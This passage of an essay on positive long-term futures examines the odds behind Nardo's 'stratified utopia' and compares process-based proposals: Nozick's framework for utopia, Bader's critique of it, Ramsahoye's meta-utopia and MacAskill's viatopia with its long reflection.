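Even 30% looks high if the risk of collapse never falls. A settlement with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each century would have only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. A 30% chance would require a risk of about one in eight million per century. But the risk might fall a long way, because the expansion of the universe would eventually carry many rivals out of each other's reach.

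Nardo calls the multiplication "naive". It is correct if the premises are independent, or if each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. The premises are probably not independent. For example, if the two sides still want different resources, neither has much reason to break the agreement. If resource compatibility raised the chance of persistence from 30% to 60%, the combined probability would double to about 10%. Depending on how the premises are related, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

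Small changes in the figures also change the result a lot. Raising all four by ten percentage points gives about 11%, and lowering them by ten gives just under 2%. Nardo doesn't claim precision, and gave a range of 5–10% in reply to the reader who raised the objection about war. Nardo also conceded to that reader that starting from the most desirable future and then asking how likely it is may give that future too much attention.

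The 5% is not the chance that a future will leave nothing to mourn, because other arrangements might satisfy people equally well. For example, familiar and strange communities could live side by side if neither minded the other. A layered cosmos would also still leave at least one side grieving over the hill in Jerusalem.

### Agreeing on a framework first

People who can't agree on a final division might still agree on rules for living together or for deciding later. *Mapping Positive Visions* distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for producing good outcomes. Stratified utopia specifies a destination, while two well-known proposals, one by the American philosopher Robert Nozick and one by William MacAskill, specify processes.

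Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, started from the problem that people disagree about which world is best. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes his view that it is "impossible simultaneously and continually to realize all social and political goods", which is close to Berlin's. Nozick imagined that people could create worlds and their inhabitants just by thinking of them. The inhabitants could do the same, so anyone who disliked a world could leave and create another. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that these stable worlds are Nozick's utopias, and that people with different values would end up in different ones.

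The model handles hostile values without anyone having to decide whether they are reasonable. A sadist can imagine a world full of victims, but they would leave, and Nozick's rules don't let him specify that they enjoy their treatment. He still has a loss by his own standards, but that loss doesn't count in the model because his ideal world isn't stable.

In the real world, people would start, join and leave communities instead of imagining worlds. Nozick thought that only a minimal state should govern these communities as a whole, protecting people from force and fraud and enforcing contracts.

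Bader points out that real communities can look stable for the wrong reasons. Suppose a woman rates her own community at 60 and another at 80, but would lose 30 by moving. She stays, though she would be happier living elsewhere. Other people stay because someone forces them to. Bader therefore treats stability as a sign of utopia only where people are free to leave and would lose nothing by moving. Even then, the test covers only a community's institutions, so a community could pass it while its members were miserable for other reasons.

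Free movement comes closest to meeting the no-loss requirement for people who care mainly about how they themselves live, and does much less for people who care about what happens in other communities. Farm animals can't move to a kinder community, so people who care about them would mourn their suffering in any community that allowed it. Total utilitarians would mourn the happy beings that nobody created. And if the engineers had already flooded the river, the pilgrims couldn't get it back by moving.

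It is also uncertain whether such a framework would last. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes how it could fail if one culture spread until it replaced all the others, or if communities closed themselves off so completely that nobody could leave. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote a passage of the article, points out that barriers against a spreading culture can also trap a community's own members. This danger applies to Nardo's firewalls too.

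Ramsahoye wants the framework to contain cultures that try to convert everyone. These cultures might accept a territory of their own because it is better than nothing, but they would keep wanting the rest, so they would still have a loss to mourn.

Someone has to protect the right to leave a community, and *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that nobody could then leave the protector's reach. The protector might also have to restrict which digital minds people create, since a community could otherwise design members who never wanted to leave. Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation, which would have much more power than a minimal state. Bader, for separate reasons, finds all three of Nozick's arguments for the minimal state unconvincing.

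MacAskill's proposal requires less agreement about how people should live. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests aiming for a temporary stage that leaves people well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which he thinks has gone badly, since many past utopias now look dystopian. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a larger aim to decide which to solve first.

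Viatopia would have things that help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would keep many futures possible, reflect on their values and try to let better arguments win. One version is the "long reflection", an earlier idea of MacAskill and Toby Ord's, in which a safe and stable society would take time to work out what the best future would be before committing to one.

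Viatopia postpones the no-loss requirement, since people in it would not yet have chosen whose values to satisfy or how. But they would still have to accept some losses while they waited. Keeping options open means sparing the river for now, because the engineers can flood the valley later but can't bring back the original shrines. Total utilitarians would also lose from the delay. If four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies passed out of reach every year, they would lose 4,000, or one in five million, during a thousand years of reflection. People who died during those years would lose whatever faster progress might have given them.

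Ramsahoye suggests combining the two proposals by starting with viatopia, to make humanity safe, and then moving to something like Nozick's framework. Nozick's rules could last indefinitely, but viatopia is meant to end, and *Mapping Positive Visions* asks who would decide when its period of reflection was over.

Viatopia also needs institutions that people can't easily overturn, and these could become permanent without anyone choosing that. One answer in *Mapping Positive Visions* is to treat them like a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree. That may not be enough, because making humanity safe could require irreversible decisions about world government and space settlement. For example, once fast ships had left for distant galaxies, people on Earth might be unable to make the settlers accept the reflection's conclusions.
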